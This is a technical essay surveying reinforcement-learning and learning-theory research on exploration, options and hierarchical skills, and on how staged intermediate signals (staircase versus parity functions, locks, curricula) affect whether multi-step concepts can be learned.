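# Can learning abstractions solve the exploration problem when concepts pay off only after several steps?

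## The exploration problem and why learning concepts in stages makes it harder

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, today usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This total normally discounts future rewards, so a reward that arrives k steps later counts for γ^k of its value, where γ is a number below 1 (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025, in the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*). A late benefit therefore has less effect on training even when the agent finds it.

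The exploration problem is how an agent can discover better actions than the ones it already knows. An agent gets the most reward by repeating what has worked so far, which is exploitation, but it can find something better only by trying actions whose results it does not know, which is exploration. A common compromise is to usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one. This works well enough when random actions lead to rewards fairly often.

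In many tasks, the agent rarely receives a reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) represents a task as a network of states connected by possible moves, and defines reward density as the share of moves that give more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. Reward is sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. The agent then explores for long periods with nothing to guide it, as *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and may settle into familiar behaviour that earns no reward. The "blind cliff walk", a toy problem used in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018), shows how long this exploration can last. The agent starts at one end of a row of N positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. Only the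 far end gives a reward. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward once, which is about a thousand steps for ten positions and about a billion for thirty.

The standard full-sized test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 video game in which the player moves through chambers, collecting keys and treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. To reach the first key and score the first points, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of completing each of the five actions, and Salimans and Chen put the resulting rate at about one reward every half a million steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually never leaves the first room, according to Uber, whose researchers worked on the game.

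### Skills, functions and features

An abstraction is a reusable unit that stands for a longer sequence or a more detailed description. Konidaris argues in *On the necessity of abstraction* that a generally intelligent agent needs abstractions. It must have rich senses and fine motor control to handle many different problems, but many of those problems are only feasible to solve in a simpler formulation made for the task. Research on this question uses three main forms of abstraction.

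A skill is a stretch of behaviour that the agent can choose as if it were one action. It is usually formalised as an option, which has three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a policy that controls the agent while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of stopping at each state. For example, "go down the ladder" could be an option. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent learns skills at one level and learns to choose among them at the level above.

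Functions play the same role in systems that write programs. Once a system has a function for squaring a number, it can use that function by name in later programs without building it again. Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues (2013) use this example in *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery*, counting the distinct pieces needed to express a set of squares. For one square, writing the number times itself takes four pieces, while defining and using a separate squaring function takes seven. Each further square adds three pieces without the function and two with it. The totals are equal at four squares, and at five the version with the function is shorter, with 15 pieces instead of 16. A learner that evaluates a useful abstraction too early can therefore see it as a loss.

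The third form is the feature, a quantity that a neural network computes internally from raw input such as the pixels of a screen. Features form as training adjusts the network, rather than being written by hand. They are short-sighted in the same way, because training favours whatever improves the score now. The forum post *Take 5 another problem for natural abstractions is laziness* points out that a network that has found one way to solve a problem gets no higher score for finding a second, so the abstractions it learns depend heavily on where it started.

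### When the first concept earns nothing

Suppose a task needs several concepts, each built on the one before, and let R(k) be the reward of a learner that has the first k of them. Payoff is staged when reward stays flat for two or more concepts before it rises, for example when R(0) = R(1) = R(2) and only R(3) is higher. A learner that keeps a change only if reward goes up will drop the first concept after finding it, because the concept brings no gain. If the learner is also penalized for storing or trying out the concept, R(1) falls below R(0), so dropping the concept raises reward.

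This is a narrower condition than sparse reward, because it depends on where the rewards fall as well as how many there are. Molinghen and Lenaerts show that counting rewards alone can be misleading. In a small maze with 101 possible moves, three of them rewarded, they disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves. This raised the share of rewarded moves, but random exploration reached the exit less often.

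The difficulty they describe is close to that of learning concepts that help only after several steps. They define a bottleneck as the smallest set of moves that separates the starting states from the goal, so every successful route has to use one of them. A bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of its moves earns more than the usual reward. They test this with a grid game where four agents must reach an exit past coloured lasers. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so the others can pass, but getting past a laser earns no reward. Two methods designed to discover subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better on this game than VDN, a simpler method already known to fail on it. When the researchers removed the unrewarded bottlenecks, both subgoal methods completed the task.

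In a second version of the game, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the agents the first time each one crossed each laser, and the agents learned a good policy much faster. Delaying that reward by a few steps made the policy worse, although the number of rewards stayed the same. The evidence comes from one family of grid games and a handful of algorithms, and crossing a laser is only a step along a route, not a concept that later concepts build on. But the experiment does isolate the effect of delaying rewards. MASER picks its subgoals by expected reward, and Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both methods can only use subgoals that are already associated with reward.

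### Four concepts at one chance in a hundred

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let a task need four concepts, and let each try have a 1/100 chance of hitting on any one of them, independently of the others. If all four must be right in the same try before anything happens, the chance is 1/100 multiplied by itself four times, and the learner needs about 100 million tries on average. If it recognises each concept when it appears, keeps it, and moves on to the next, it needs about 100 tries for each, or 400 in all. Partial recognition falls in between:

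| What the learner can recognise | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each concept as it appears | 4 × 100 = 400 |
| Each completed pair | 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 |
| The first three together, then the fourth | 1,000,000 + 100 = 1,000,100 |
| Only the complete set of four | 100,000,000 |

The longest stretch without a signal accounts for almost all the tries the learner needs. In the third row, the fourth concept adds almost no tries, but the learner still needs a million.

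The example is a small version of one by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar trying combinations blindly would try fifty billion billion on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average drops to 500. Simon warned that his example may exaggerate the saving, since it treats every arrangement as equally likely. It still shows that the saving depends on the defect in the lock, because turning the dials more cleverly would not help the burglar if they didn't click.

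Simon's other illustration is about preserving partial progress. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and phone calls interrupt them both. The first loses the whole unfinished watch each time, while the second builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. The second prospers, but he already knows which parts belong together. A learner whose concepts become useful only after several steps has to discover this, so it needs the click, which signals that a partial solution is right, as well as the stable subassembly, which preserves it.

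Without the click, the learner could keep all hundred candidates for each of the four concepts. It would discard nothing useful, but there would be 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 ways to choose one candidate for each concept, which is the original hundred million. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes a similar problem in practice. Most methods for discovering skills aim each skill at one exact situation, down to irrelevant details, so each skill is useful in only a few places, and the agent collects so many that they get in the way of earning reward. Researchers working on rule-learning programs met the same problem in the 1980s and named it the utility problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* recounts that the overhead of using learned rules could make problem solving take more computation after learning than before.

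### What could do the recognising

An intermediate signal is anything that marks an unfinished step as worth keeping. Simon traced all such selectivity to information from the environment, either from noting where the paths already tried have led or from experience with similar problems. The candidates in later work are these:

- Milestone rewards: a designer pays for an intermediate step as soon as the learner completes it.
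- Novelty: the learner rewards itself for reaching situations it has rarely met.
- Structure of the environment: the learner looks for regions with few connections between them and practises getting from one to another.
- Compression of solved tasks: the learner keeps the pieces that make its existing solutions shorter to write down.
- Easier tasks: a simple problem pays off after one concept, so ordinary reward marks that concept.
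- Prior data: records of earlier behaviour, or a model trained on human text, already contain useful units.
- A teacher: somebody who knows the solution demonstrates it, or specifies which skills to combine.

Each of these approaches has a drawback. Milestones, prior data and teachers rely on knowledge that somebody already had. Compression and easier tasks work only if the agent can solve some problems at the start. Novelty and structure need neither, but they don't depend on the goal and can pick out the wrong subgoals. Some of the subgoals that Bagaria and colleagues' agent discovered were tied to moving enemies, which the agent does not control.

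### The hope and the worry

Abstractions might shorten the search. Klissarov and colleagues argue that skills should help because subgoals are easier to reach than the final goal, an agent that commits to a skill travels somewhere instead of jittering in place, and there are fewer decisions to get right. Lintunen and Machado (2026) measure the last effect in Montezuma's Revenge in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions with single actions, but only a handful with the options that their agent, Wayfarer, discovered in the first room. Two of the options they examined also worked in rooms the agent had never visited, where they descended ladders, used ropes and avoided skulls. Dechter and colleagues give evidence that learned functions can help too. Their system solved almost none of its problems in the first round, but after it extracted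 common parts from those few solutions, it was soon solving many.

Finding useful abstractions may itself require the search they are meant to shorten. Once the options exist, an agent can reach the key in a handful of decisions, but that count leaves out the work of discovering the options. Klissarov and colleagues warn that working out a problem's hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem directly. A learner can make up for this extra effort over many later tasks or reduce it by reusing existing knowledge, but a learner stuck on its first staged problem may have neither later tasks nor relevant knowledge. Lintunen and Machado point out that methods that derive skills from reward have nothing to learn from when reward is sparse, and that methods that start from given subgoals assume what the agent was supposed to discover, so they rely on the structure of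 the environment instead. *Multi-level meta-reinforcement learning with skill-based curriculum* (2026) shows that skills on several levels can make sparse-reward problems easier to solve, but a teacher specifies which skills should combine, and the paper leaves learning those connections without the teacher to future work.

A signal can also solve the exploration problem without any abstraction. Salimans and Chen recorded one human game of Montezuma's Revenge and started their agent near the end of the recording, moving the starting point back whenever at least a fifth of the attempts matched the human's score from there. On the cliff walk, this reduced the number of steps needed from about 2^N to about N^2. In the game, the agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. The agent had no options or library, but it relied on a demonstration from a person who had already found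 the way.

The number of levels matters as much as the source of the signal. Wayfarer's options consist of single actions, so it has only one level of skill. Bagaria and colleagues' agent uses old skills to reach places where it finds new ones, but every new skill is still a policy over single actions. In the 1/100 example, a task with one concept takes about 100 tries whether or not the learner can recognise partial progress. With two concepts, it takes about 10,000 tries without that recognition and 200 with it, and with four, 100 million and 400. Even a high score with one level of skill is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can learn concepts that pay off only after several steps.

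## What exploration theory proves about searching with and without skills

A combination lock is a simple setting for counting what skills do to a search. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after 20 correct presses in a row. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and an agent that presses at random needs that many attempts on average. Now suppose the agent has eight options, each a fixed run of five presses, and the code consists of four of them. An attempt then takes four choices instead of 20, and there are only 8^4 = 4,096 ways to make them. Other sets of options give very different results:

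| What the agent chooses from | Average number of random attempts |
|---|---|
| The two single presses | 2^20 = 1,048,576 |
| Eight options, including the four needed | 8^4 = 4,096 |
| The same eight options and the two single presses | about 10^4 = 10,000 |
| All 32 possible runs of five presses | 32^4 = 1,048,576 |
| The two single presses and eight options that never fit the code | 10^20 |

Options shorten the search by leaving out some runs of presses, so an agent with options for all 32 possible runs gains nothing. Options that never fit the code make the search much longer, because they lower the chance of each correct press from one in two to one in ten, and the agent needs 20 correct presses. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that learn from recorded data. In its estimates, the number of samples needed grows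 in proportion to the number of skills, and a hierarchy whose skills must cover every sequence of actions needs more samples than a policy without skills.

The figure of 4,096 also leaves out the attempts needed to find the options. If the lock clicked after every fifth correct press, the agent could test the 32 possible runs for each part of the code and finish within 4 × 32 = 128 attempts. Without a click, the agent can't tell which runs of five presses are correct until the lock opens.

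### Exploring by optimism and visit counts

Random choice is a poor way to explore, and other algorithms have much better guarantees. E3 and R-max, both from around 2000, count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. E3 uses the counts to identify the part of the environment the agent has explored well, then plans either to collect reward within that part or to reach its edge. R-max treats every action the agent has rarely tried as if it gave the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries those actions, and either finds the reward or learns that it isn't there. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty.

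A later algorithm, UCRL, considers every model of the environment that is consistent with its data and acts as if the most favourable one were true. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, give a bound on this regret after T steps that is proportional to D × S × √(A × T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D, the diameter, is the average time the best route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. The bound is polynomial in the number of states and grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

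Suppose the lock displays the number of correct presses so far and returns to zero after a mistake. It then has 21 states. An agent that remembers which button failed at each position makes at most one mistake per position, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt. The agent needs no skills, even though it receives no reward until the lock opens. The display works like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe.

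If the lock displays nothing, the agent can tell its situations apart only by the presses it has made. There are 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 such histories, including the empty one, so a bound polynomial in the number of states is no better than trying every code. Parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of certain inputs are on, are a standard example of the same difficulty, because knowing all but one of those inputs reveals nothing about the answer.

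Learning concepts can resemble the lock without a display. If a learner can hold any subset of 100 candidate concepts, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible states of knowledge, and the learner can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Almost every combination is new, so the learner can't use novelty alone to tell which ones are worth pursuing. If each concept can also be used to build others, learning one adds more candidates.

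### What a given set of options is worth

Theorems about options compare them with efficient exploration algorithms such as UCRL, a harder test than random search. The early results assume that the agent already has good options. A 2014 bound by Brunskill and Li covers environments with finitely many states and depends on the number of choices and the task's length in decisions. It favours options when there are fewer of them than single actions, or when each lasts several steps. Mann and Mannor, also in 2014, analysed planning with options when states vary continuously. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) object that these results rely on near-optimal options, which are typically unavailable in practice.

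Fruit and Lazaric do not require the options to be near-optimal, but they still assume a fixed set that the agent receives at the start. They prove that regret splits into two parts:

total regret = regret while learning to choose among the options + T × (best average reward with any policy − best average reward with these options)

The part multiplied by T grows for as long as the agent runs, unless the options allow the best behaviour. A small set of options can therefore speed up learning but limit what the agent can achieve. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses this result to argue for a richer set of behaviours than one skill for each of a few reward functions.

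To bound the learning part, Fruit and Lazaric assume that every option eventually ends, that another can start wherever one ends, and that the agent can still travel between all the states where options start or end. The agent must also know limits on rewards and durations. They then consider options that permit the best policy, are no more numerous than the single actions, and have a maximum duration. Such options have a lower regret bound than single actions if they last long enough without making the environment much harder to cross.

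Their example is a square grid, d cells wide, with a target in one cell. Four options move the agent left, right, up or down for at most m steps, and each can stop after any step. The best m is roughly the square root of d, and the ratio of the regret bound with options to the bound without them then shrinks in proportion to d^(−1/4). A grid 16 times as wide therefore halves the ratio. If each option must instead move exactly m steps, the best policy is still available, but an agent may have no direct way to reach the next cell. The diameter rises by a factor of 1 + m^2, and no value of m meets the condition for an improvement. Comparing upper bounds can mislead, but Fruit and Lazaric also measured regret in simulations with flexible stopping. As options grew longer, regret first fell below that of single actions and later rose above it.

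*An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a regret bound for tasks of fixed length. The bound falls as the average option lasts longer, because the agent then makes fewer decisions per attempt. The paper also extends the analysis to an agent that learns its options in an initial phase.

Experiments by Nachum and colleagues suggest that skills help mainly by changing what experience the agent collects. On four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze or pushes blocks, hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary agents, which had no skills, made almost no progress. The researchers then trained an ordinary agent on experience that a hierarchical agent had collected, using rewards summed over several steps. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.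 The best hierarchical agent had one level of skill and a ready-made intermediate reward, which its lower level earned by approaching map coordinates that the upper level chose.

### Finding the options

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) prove in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* that computing the best options is NP-hard. The best options here are the smallest set that lets a standard planning method finish within a given number of passes. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof starts from set cover, the hard problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. Each set becomes a possible shortcut to the goal, and each item becomes a state that must be close enough to a shortcut.

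Even approximating the smallest set of options is hard. When actions can have random outcomes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result much better than returning all the candidate options, under a standard assumption about computational complexity. When outcomes are certain, Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a set at most a logarithmic factor larger than the smallest one. But the algorithm takes more computation than solving the original task, so they recommend it for evaluating other methods and not for planning.

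These theorems assume that the agent has a complete model of the environment and that each option leads from one particular state to another. They concern planning, and Jinnai and colleagues note that options useful for planning may not be useful for learning. The results also describe the worst case, so quick methods may still find good options in many environments.

*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019), also by Jinnai and co-workers, gives a more encouraging result for exploration. It represents the environment as a network of states that an agent wanders through at random. The cover time is the average number of steps the agent needs to visit every state, and it limits how long a distant reward can remain undiscovered. Minimizing the cover time directly is thought to be NP-hard, so the method instead looks for the two states that are farthest apart by a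 measure of how well the network is connected, and adds options between them.

Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), states that adding two such options improves an upper bound on the cover time, provided that the network's second-smallest eigenvalue occurs only once. The theorem does not guarantee that the cover time itself falls by the same amount. The structure of the environment serves as the intermediate signal, so the agent needs no reward to choose its options. However, visiting every state takes at least about as many steps as there are states, so this method still needs exponentially many steps when there are exponentially many states.

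### Learning a hierarchy and exploring at once

Recent theory drops the assumption that the agent already knows how to carry out its skills. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, analyse an agent that learns its skills and how to choose among them in parallel, using optimism at both levels. Their main example is a building of similar rooms. Each skill is a way of reaching a particular exit, and what the agent learns about moving through one room can be used in all the others.

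When rewards are sparse, the hierarchical algorithm's bound on the number of attempts does not depend directly on the number of rooms. The bound for the same kind of algorithm without a hierarchy is larger by a factor equal to the number of rooms, so with 100 rooms it is 100 times as large. Both bounds apply when the agent must be almost certain of its answer. In simulations with up to 18 × 18 rooms, the number of attempts the hierarchical algorithm needed grew with the square root of the number of rooms, because larger buildings require longer routes. The algorithm without a hierarchy became too slow to run at 11 × 11 rooms.

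The theorem assumes that the agent is given the division into rooms, the reward for the whole task, and a separate reward for each skill, earned by reaching the right exit. It also requires that a policy scoring almost perfectly on a skill's own reward has almost the same effect on the whole task as the best policy for that skill. Jonsson and colleagues show how this requirement can fail, using a skill whose reward is 1 for leaving by the correct door and 0.99 for leaving by another. A policy that always takes the wrong door scores almost perfectly but puts the agent in the wrong room. In every example they know of that meets their conditions, the best policy for each skill always ends in one particular state.

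In *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025), a designer instead divides the environment into blocks and supplies a simplified model of how they connect and what reward each offers. The algorithm, RARL, uses this model to plan a route. When it enters a block for which it has no suitable option, it practises until it has learned one. If the option earns less than the model predicted, RARL lowers the prediction and plans again. Predictions that are too high therefore encourage exploration, as they do in R-max.

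Cipollone and colleagues prove that the number of attempts in which RARL performs badly is polynomial in the number of blocks and the amount of experience needed to learn each option. The map may overestimate rewards but must never underestimate what is possible, and the connections it shows must be achievable. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reliably learn individual options and that old options keep working as it adds new ones. RARL cannot redraw the blocks. A further result is that such a map can shorten the task only when crossing a block takes several steps and rewards are rare.

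Both algorithms learn to perform skills whose purpose the designer has already specified. The agent earns a local reward for reaching a room's exit before it has reached the final goal, so each skill is rewarded as soon as the agent learns it. The theorems also cover only one level of skills and one level of choices among them. They do not show how an agent could discover a first concept that is useful only because it makes a second and third possible.

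### The ideal Bayesian agent

In principle, an agent can decide to learn a concept that brings no reward yet. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each way the world might be, and updates it with every observation. An ideal Bayesian agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward, including the value of anything it might learn.

Suppose learning each of three concepts takes effort equivalent to 10 units of reward. The concepts bring no reward separately, but there is some chance that together they bring 1,000. If the agent initially believes that chance is 5%, the expected reward is 50 and the total effort is 30, so it learns all three. At 2%, the expected reward is only 20, so it would not commit to learning all three. But if learning the first concept reveals whether the other two will work, the agent can stop early. Its expected effort is then 10 + 0.02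 × 20 = 10.4, which is less than 20, so learning the first concept is worthwhile. That concept still brings no reward by itself, so the intermediate signal is the change in the agent's beliefs.

This depends on having an informative prior. On the lock without a display, an ideal agent that considers every code equally likely needs about 524,000 attempts on average, because it can only avoid repeating itself. If its prior limits the code to four choices from the eight known runs, it needs about 2,000. The prior and the set of options contain the same knowledge here, because both exclude most of the possible codes.

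Computing the ideal plan is usually infeasible. Every action can produce several observations, each of which changes the agent's beliefs and therefore its best next action. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, planning 20 steps ahead means considering 4^20 possible histories, or about a trillion. Posterior sampling is a substitute that takes less computation. Before each attempt, the agent draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that world. Unlike the ideal agent, it doesn't deliberately give up reward to gain information.

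Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a prior about hierarchy can lower the regret bound for posterior sampling. They divide an environment into parts, some of which are copies of one another. The usual bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Their bound replaces that number with M × √K, where M is the size of the largest part, including its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of part. For a building of about 2,500 states, with rooms of at most 25 states and four types of room, M × √K is 25 × 2 = 50, so the bound is about 50 times lower.

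The agent must know where the divisions lie and which parts are alike, but not what happens inside them. The guarantee holds on average over the worlds that the prior allows, so it doesn't cover a world with a different structure. Approximate planning can add a loss that grows with every attempt.

*Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2012) presents a method that learns the rewards for subtasks, which a designer usually has to set. In experiments, it learned faster than methods without priors, "given sensible priors", but it still used a task hierarchy as a separate source of information. Klissarov and colleagues likewise stress that a hierarchy's benefit depends on how well it matches the problem, and that a poor match can slow learning.

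The agent still needs to get a sensible prior from somewhere. It could build one from earlier tasks, but Konidaris points out that it would then have to predict from limited data which options later tasks will need.

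## What learning theory proves about functions built in steps

The lock without a display has a counterpart in supervised learning, where the learner receives examples with the right answers. Suppose each input is a string of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the answer is the product of ten of them, x1x2…x10. This product is a parity function because it is −1 when an odd number of the ten are −1. The learner does not know which ten numbers matter, and there are 30,045,015 ways to choose them.

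This learner has plenty of examples and answers, but no sign that a partly correct choice is better than a wrong one. If error is the average squared difference between prediction and answer, always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Predicting any wrong product gives an error of 2, even if it contains nine of the right inputs, because it has the wrong sign half the time. The payoff is staged because the error falls only when the product includes all ten right inputs.

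The staircase function x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2…x10 contains the same product of ten inputs, along with the nine shorter products that lead up to it. Always predicting 0 now gives an error of 10, and each term the learner adds lowers the error by 1, so the shorter products act as milestone rewards. A learner could test the 30 single inputs, keep x1, test the 29 ways of extending it, and continue in the same way, using at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 tests.

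### How gradient descent climbs the staircase

Neural networks learn by gradient descent instead of testing candidates one at a time. Gradient descent computes, for each weight in the network, how the average error would change if that weight changed slightly. These values make up the gradient. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

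In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on both functions, with 30 inputs and products of up to ten. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the single product. The researchers also measured how strongly the network's output matched each term of the staircase, and found that it learned x1 first, then x1x2, and so on up to the product of ten. They found the same contrast between the two functions when they used a fixed set of 60,000 examples, when they biased the inputs towards +1, and when they drew the inputs from a bell curve.

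Their proof uses a simplified network that learns one neuron at a time, which makes the mechanism easy to follow. Take the target x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3:

1. A neuron that receives only x2 stays at zero, because x2 alone has no correlation with the answers. A neuron that receives x1 learns to output it.
2. The part of the target still missing is x1x2 + x1x2x3. A neuron that receives x2 from the input and x1 from the earlier neuron learns their product.
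3. Only x1x2x3 is now missing, and a neuron that receives x1x2 and x3 learns it.

On the single product, the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs matter. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain this with a bound that Shalev-Shwartz and co-workers proved in 2017. The gradient's variance across possible targets is at most the square of a limit on the network's own gradients, divided by the number of targets. With 30,045,015 targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no more than about 1/5,500 of that limit. Random error in an estimated gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it to the same level takes roughly 30 million examples.

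### Three definitions of a climbable function

Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of inputs. Three papers describe which products must appear in the sum for a network to learn the function efficiently.

The 2021 staircase property requires that, for every product of two or more inputs in the sum, the sum also contains that product with one input removed. The weights must also lie between 1/M and M in size for some number M, so that no step is too small to detect. Abbe and colleagues prove that their simplified network learns any such function in time polynomial in M, the number of inputs and the number of terms. The network has sparse random connections and neurons that square their input, and it trains layer by layer. The explicit bound on running time contains an exponent of 172,368, so it gives no guidance about practical training times, for which the experiments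 are better evidence.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one input that no earlier term contains. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 qualifies, although it contains no product of two or three inputs. The function x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3x4 adds two new inputs at once. The theorem covers very wide two-layer networks trained by SGD on functions that depend on a fixed number of the d inputs. The merged-staircase property is necessary for such networks to learn these functions from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient, except for weights on the terms that a random draw would almost never produce.

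The first of those two functions shows that an intermediate signal does not have to mark every intermediate concept. The network learns from the four single terms which inputs matter, and can then fit their product without a separate reward for x1x2 or x1x2x3. This takes little computation only when few inputs matter, because the number of possible products grows from 1,024 with ten known inputs to about 10^15 with 50.

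Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to larger jumps. For a given order of the terms, count how many new inputs each term adds and take the largest count. The leap complexity, L, is the smallest value that any order can achieve. A full staircase has a leap of 1, while a single product of k inputs has a leap of k. The paper conjectures that the number of SGD steps grows as d^(L−1), or as d when L is 1, apart from logarithmic factors. Each step uses one new example. The table applies this to functions whose longest term is a product of ten, with d = 100:

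| Lengths of the products in the sum | Leap | Order of SGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 10 | 100^9 = 10^18 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 10 | 7 | 100^6 = 10^12 |
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 100^4 = 10^8 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Every length from 1 to 10 | 1 | 100 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. One halfway term lowers the figure far more than three terms near the start do, because the figure depends on the longest gap, as in the example with four concepts.

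The scaling remains a conjecture in general, but the 2023 paper proves a version of it for inputs drawn from a bell curve and for certain sums in which each term extends the one before. The proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with bounded weights. For inputs of ±1, the paper also proves a matching lower bound, which shows that algorithms that learn only from noisy measurements of correlation with the answers need on the order of d^L measurements. In an experiment with ordinary SGD and 100 inputs, the target had products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in four drops separated by long plateaus, which were longest before the largest leaps.

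Intermediate terms help only a learner that can build new features from those it has already found. Kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features, need on the order of d^10 examples for every row of the table, or 10^20 when d is 100, so the full staircase is as hard for them as the single product. Learning abstractions therefore makes a very large difference here, provided the answers contain a signal for the intermediate ones.

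### Hidden progress while the error stays flat

A network can make progress on learning a single product long before its error falls. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on products of two to four inputs out of as many as 30. With a suitable learning rate, the networks reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most cases, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

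Measurements of the weights showed steady movement during the plateau, which suggests that SGD was not wandering at random until it happened on the answer. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Wider networks, which could try more guesses at once, also learned only slightly faster.

Barak and colleagues illustrate the cause with a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. The neuron is active when the sum of its inputs is positive, so it takes a majority vote. The change in the weight on input xi depends on the average of xi times the answer, over the strings that activate the neuron. If xi is one of the k relevant inputs, multiplying the answer by xi cancels it, since xi × xi = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If xi is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 inputs. For even k, a majority vote correlates slightly more strongly with the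 shorter product, so the weights on relevant inputs change slightly more. The difference shrinks as d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples.

So a flat error curve is weak evidence that training has achieved nothing. A learner that keeps a change only when its score visibly improves would discard these small gains, whereas gradient descent accumulates them. But the learner may not be able to use them early. Abbe and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that if a network with few neurons stops training its first layer too soon, no second layer can fit the product, even with unlimited data.

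Hidden progress also doesn't stop the total computation from growing exponentially with k. The known lower bound for algorithms that learn from noisy correlations grows as d^k, so each additional relevant input multiplies the minimum computation by about d. There are 27,405 possible products of four inputs out of 30, which was the hardest case in these experiments, and over a thousand times as many products of ten. The network also doesn't build one concept on another. In an idealised network that Barak and colleagues analyse mathematically, the weights on all k relevant inputs grow together, and the error stays at 49% or higher for almost all of training.

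A learner that knows the answer is a product can avoid most of this computation. Each example then gives one linear equation about which inputs belong to the product. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, needs about d examples and d^3 operations. For 30 inputs, that is about 27,000 operations, however many of the inputs matter. But the method requires every answer to be correct, and researchers believe that if even a small share are wrong, the computation needed again grows exponentially with k. Prior knowledge replaces the intermediate signal here, as it did for the ideal Bayesian agent.

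### Adding easier inputs

Training on easier inputs first can provide a signal without changing the function. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies a dataset in which most strings are balanced between +1 and −1, but a small share are mostly +1. Since multiplying by +1 changes nothing, the label of a string with a single −1 shows whether that position is part of the product.

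Strings with several −1s still help on average. Suppose each number is +1 with probability 0.9, so that its average is 0.8, and the answer is the product of ten of them. The answer multiplied by a relevant input averages 0.8^9, or about 0.134. For an irrelevant input, the average is 0.8^11, or about 0.086. A learner can use this difference to identify the relevant inputs one at a time from the easier strings. With balanced strings, both averages are zero.

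The researchers sort the strings by how many −1s they contain, which requires no knowledge of the product. They train the first layer of a two-layer network on the easy strings and the second layer on the full dataset. For products of fixed length, this takes about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs in each string. If the easy strings make up less than a d^(−4) fraction of the data and the product multiplies at least six inputs, training in random order takes at least about d^2 steps. For strings of 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 steps with sorting and at least 10,000 in random order.

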